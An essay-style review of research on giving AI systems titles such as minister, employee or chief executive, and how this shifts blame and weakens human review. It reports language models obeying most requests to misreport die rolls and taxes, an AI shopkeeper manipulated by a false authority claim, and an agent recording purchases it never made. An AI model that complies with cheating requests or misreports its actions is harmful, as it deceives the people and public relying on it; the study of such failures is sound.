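The managers who read about ALEX-3 also took less responsibility for the documents. When dividing 100 points of responsibility, they gave themselves about 42 and the AI system about 27, while those who had read about a tool gave themselves 51 and the AI system 19. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the idea by imagining a spreadsheet called Steve. People usually blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but after using the name for a while, "you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told the researchers colleagues already talked this way about an AI agent called Kevin. If the effect is real, a title could shield people from blame inside an office without anyone planning it.

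In the same subgroup, the share of managers who asked for a second reviewer rose from 50% to about 72%. Wiles and colleagues see this as a way of avoiding careful checking, but it may also have been good judgment. The experiment paid managers who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching most. The AI employee label made managers' requests match their performance about 17 percentage points more often. A second reviewer would limit the damage from weaker checking, unless the label had the same effect on that person.

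The label did not make managers noticeably more willing to let AI make decisions alone. In companies without AI on their charts, about 41% of those who had read about a tool favoured giving AI at least some decisions without human involvement. The share was about six points higher among those who had read about an AI employee, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the effect was no larger in companies with AI on their charts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a title might shift real authority without changing anyone's opinion about who should hold formal authority. An official could believe that humans must make the decisions and still check Diella's work less carefully than she would check a spreadsheet.

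The subgroup result calls for caution. If the survey's 23% also held in the experiment, the subgroup contained only about 190 managers, or about 60 for each label. Companies also choose whether to put AI on their charts, and those that do are larger and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues tested company size, industry and managers' use of AI as explanations, but none accounted for the pattern.

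A more awkward problem is that finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while those given ALEX-3 as a colleague read that it had been on the team for six months. Some may have checked ALEX-3's drafts less because they expected an established colleague to be reliable. A cleaner test would have said that the tool had also been in use for six months.

ALEX-3 was also a subordinate, whereas an AI minister or director outranks most of the people who handle its output. We can't tell from the experiment whether officials would find it harder to correct an AI superior, or would find the idea of one so absurd that they'd check its work eagerly.

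If the subgroup result holds, it suggests that a title affects deference only where an organisation has made it part of ordinary work. Albanian procurement staff have not yet received any rankings from Diella, so its title probably has little effect on them. Samruk-Kazyna is closer to the companies in the subgroup, because its staff already work with assistants that share SKAI's name.

The experiment also shows that human review can be weak even when the AI has no title. In companies with no AI on their organization charts, managers who thought they were checking a tool's drafts caught only about 42% of the planted errors. They had little time, as do many officials. A rule that a human must sign off on Diella's recommendations would therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears if the human has 20 minutes for five files.

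The label had no clear effect on managers' worries about their jobs or on their willingness to spend time learning to work with AI. This does not support the idea that a title leads people to let their skills decline, but one short exercise is a poor test of a decline that would take years.

### Grander titles

In a 2022 study by Jeon, people thought a chatbot was more knowledgeable, and were more willing to follow its recommendations, when its title was customer service manager rather than representative. *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) describes that study and reports three experiments, each with about 300 people, on when a lower title works better.

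People were more willing to use an AI system with a higher title, such as "manager" or "teacher", for tutoring and for everyday tasks such as organising their work. They preferred an "assistant" for managing credit, which they considered more critical. Yanit thinks people feel vulnerable when a lot is at stake and protect their own status by thinking less of a machine that seems to rank above them.

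A grand title might not backfire with everyone in procurement and investment, despite the large sums involved, because Yanit defines a critical task partly by how much harm a failure could do to the person using the system. An official who approves a bad contract for school buses is spending public money and may lose nothing herself, while a company that loses the tender might have to lay off staff. The title "minister" could therefore make officials more comfortable with Diella's rankings and bidders more suspicious of them. Nobody has tested this, and willingness to use a service is different from willingness to overrule it.

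Even the term "AI" may affect trust. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) compared a human manager with a system that was given one of six names. When the task was to evaluate someone's work, people trusted the system less than the human whatever it was called, but the gap was smaller for a "sophisticated statistical model" than for "artificial intelligence". A government that wants officials to trust its software might therefore do better to give it a dull name than to call it a minister.

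Describing a system in human terms does not reliably make people trust it more either. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious products, some of which used humanlike language. Overall, the humanlike descriptions did not increase trust, although the result varied with the kind of product. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) found that people's gender bias carried over to AI managers. In that study, teams of three worked under a human or AI manager presented as male, female or neither, and the manager chose one member for an award. Diella's female avatar could therefore affect how people respond to it, whatever its rank.

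Most of these studies asked people what they thought of a system, which may be a poor guide to what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Some saw a label warning them about the flattery or its effects. The labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, but did not reduce its influence. Officials might similarly joke about the virtual minister and still accept its ranking.

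### Advice and decisions in government

The public seems to distinguish between AI that advises politicians and AI that replaces them. In an early study, *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about three ways of deciding the EU's budget: politicians alone (the current arrangement), politicians together with an AI system, and an AI system alone.

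People considered the present arrangement the most democratic. They rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. When Rama retreated from having Diella decide tenders to having it help with them, he therefore moved towards what people in this study would accept.

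But a politician who approves every proposal unread is also, on paper, deciding together with AI, and the study doesn't show whether people would accept this habitual delegation. It also dates from before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may have changed.

Officials' behaviour is more relevant to delegation than public opinion. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong. They gave people the same prediction, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

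In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more careful. The investigation of AKSHI could have a similar effect on Albanian officials.

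These results count against the idea that officials defer to a machine just because it is a machine. They are weaker evidence about an official who has used the same system for three years and rarely seen it fail. The algorithm in these experiments gave a prediction, while a language model can add two pages of fluent reasons, which may be more persuasive. Wiles and colleagues used drafts from generative AI in their experiment and also found no general tendency for people to check less when the AI had a title.

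### Handing over a task and staying honest

People who fear that Diella will shield officials expect those officials to do things through a machine that they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They had 597 people report ten die rolls, and paid one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had to have a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

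| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same as in the first experiment. The pattern probably arises because someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one. Someone using the dial can ask for profit and leave the method to the machine.

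The comparison between the rule and the dial applies to procurement. A minister might hesitate to write "give my friend's company ten extra points", because anyone could see what it meant. He might feel more comfortable asking the system to put more weight on "local experience", knowing that his friend's company has the most. A government could try to discourage this by requiring officials to state scoring rules exactly and publish them before the tender opens.

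Köbis and colleagues also let people write instructions in ordinary language, as one does with a chatbot. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. People asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. In a similar experiment on taxes, where the money went to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income than human helpers, on average 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

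The larger difference was in how the helpers responded. Across the two tasks, human helpers obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, three language models obeyed 98% of such requests and a fourth obeyed 79%. In the tax task, the models obeyed about 60%. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best when Köbis and colleagues added it to each user's instructions, but usually did not stop cheating completely. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so current models may behave differently.

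This supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry about replacing clerks who can refuse an order. It is weaker evidence about titles, because none of the machines had one. There was also no public to deceive, and nobody risked punishment. An official who rigs a tender may go to prison, and Köbis and colleagues mention that machines may leave more evidence than human helpers do, so Diella could offer that official little protection.

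### An AI board and an AI chief executive

Deferring to a machine does less harm if the machine is good at the job. Researchers at INSEAD, a French business school, and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared six boards of human executives with one board of chatbots. Each board had the same agenda for a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight points, including the quality of the decisions, the use of facts and how well the chair did.

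Stern (2026) reports in *Aye, robot*, a column in the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors, that the AI board did better than the humans on almost every measure. Assessors thought that the humans often "circled around options" and made little use of the papers. The AI board cited figures from the documents and ended with clear next steps. It did worse at the informal parts of a board's work, such as building trust. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* concludes, according to its summary, that AI boards won't replace humans but can help them plan and find blind spots.

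The assessors judged how the boards discussed a business case but could not tell whether their decisions would have made money. A chatbot that has just read every page will naturally quote more figures than a busy executive. There was also only one AI board, and some of the judges were AI systems, which might favour AI-written prose. Most importantly, nobody on any of the boards risked losing their savings in a lawsuit, had relatives among the suppliers or faced political pressure. The absence of these pressures may have made the human boards look better, but it may equally have helped the AI board, since nobody had a reason to rig its instructions.

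We also can't infer much from the result about VITAL or SKAI, each of which joined a board of humans. Stadler and Reeves describe a closer case in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*. They brought AI into a company's executive meetings for a year and concluded that it was valuable because it was different from the humans. That is encouraging for an AI observer whose job is to raise points that others have missed, but Stadler and Reeves ran the project themselves and had no similar company without AI for comparison.

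For *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop with real customers in its San Francisco office, working with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. The shopkeeper, named Claudius, lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into discounts. In the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent, Seymour Cash, with the title of chief executive, and Claudius had to ask it for approval.

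Seymour Cash, the chief executive, sent strict messages such as "All financial decisions require CEO approval." Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But although Seymour Cash had formal authority, it approved 89% of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop more than discounts would have.

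Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they therefore shared many of the same weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A human board that asks one AI system to check another's work could have the same problem if both systems use the same model.

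The shop started making money, but Anthropic suspects it did so in spite of the chief executive. Better tools helped, and so did a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which seems to have contributed more than the chief executive's title.

Project Vend included some of the outside pressure that the board experiment lacked. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on the chief executive's name, and Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive. The humans running the project took back control, which was easy because they owned the shop and had never given Claudius direct access to payments.

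Andon Labs has since given an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit from a shop, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop's website, Andon Market, gives Luna's title as "Owner". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna interviewed and hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The firm bears the liability that a human owner would normally have, so the experiment can't show how the shop would fare without that backing.

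Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could run the original vending machine much better. He has an interest in saying so, but he also admitted that the agents do worse in more complicated businesses. When about 25 journalists gave another of the firm's agents their orders at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it had not made. It rejected a forged letter that claimed the authority of senior staff, so it was harder to fool with a false title than Claudius had been.

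The firm's café in Stockholm is a rare case of people working under an AI manager, called Mona. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They plainly weren't in awe of Mona, but it still chose what the café bought, whereas Diella has not made such decisions for the Albanian state.
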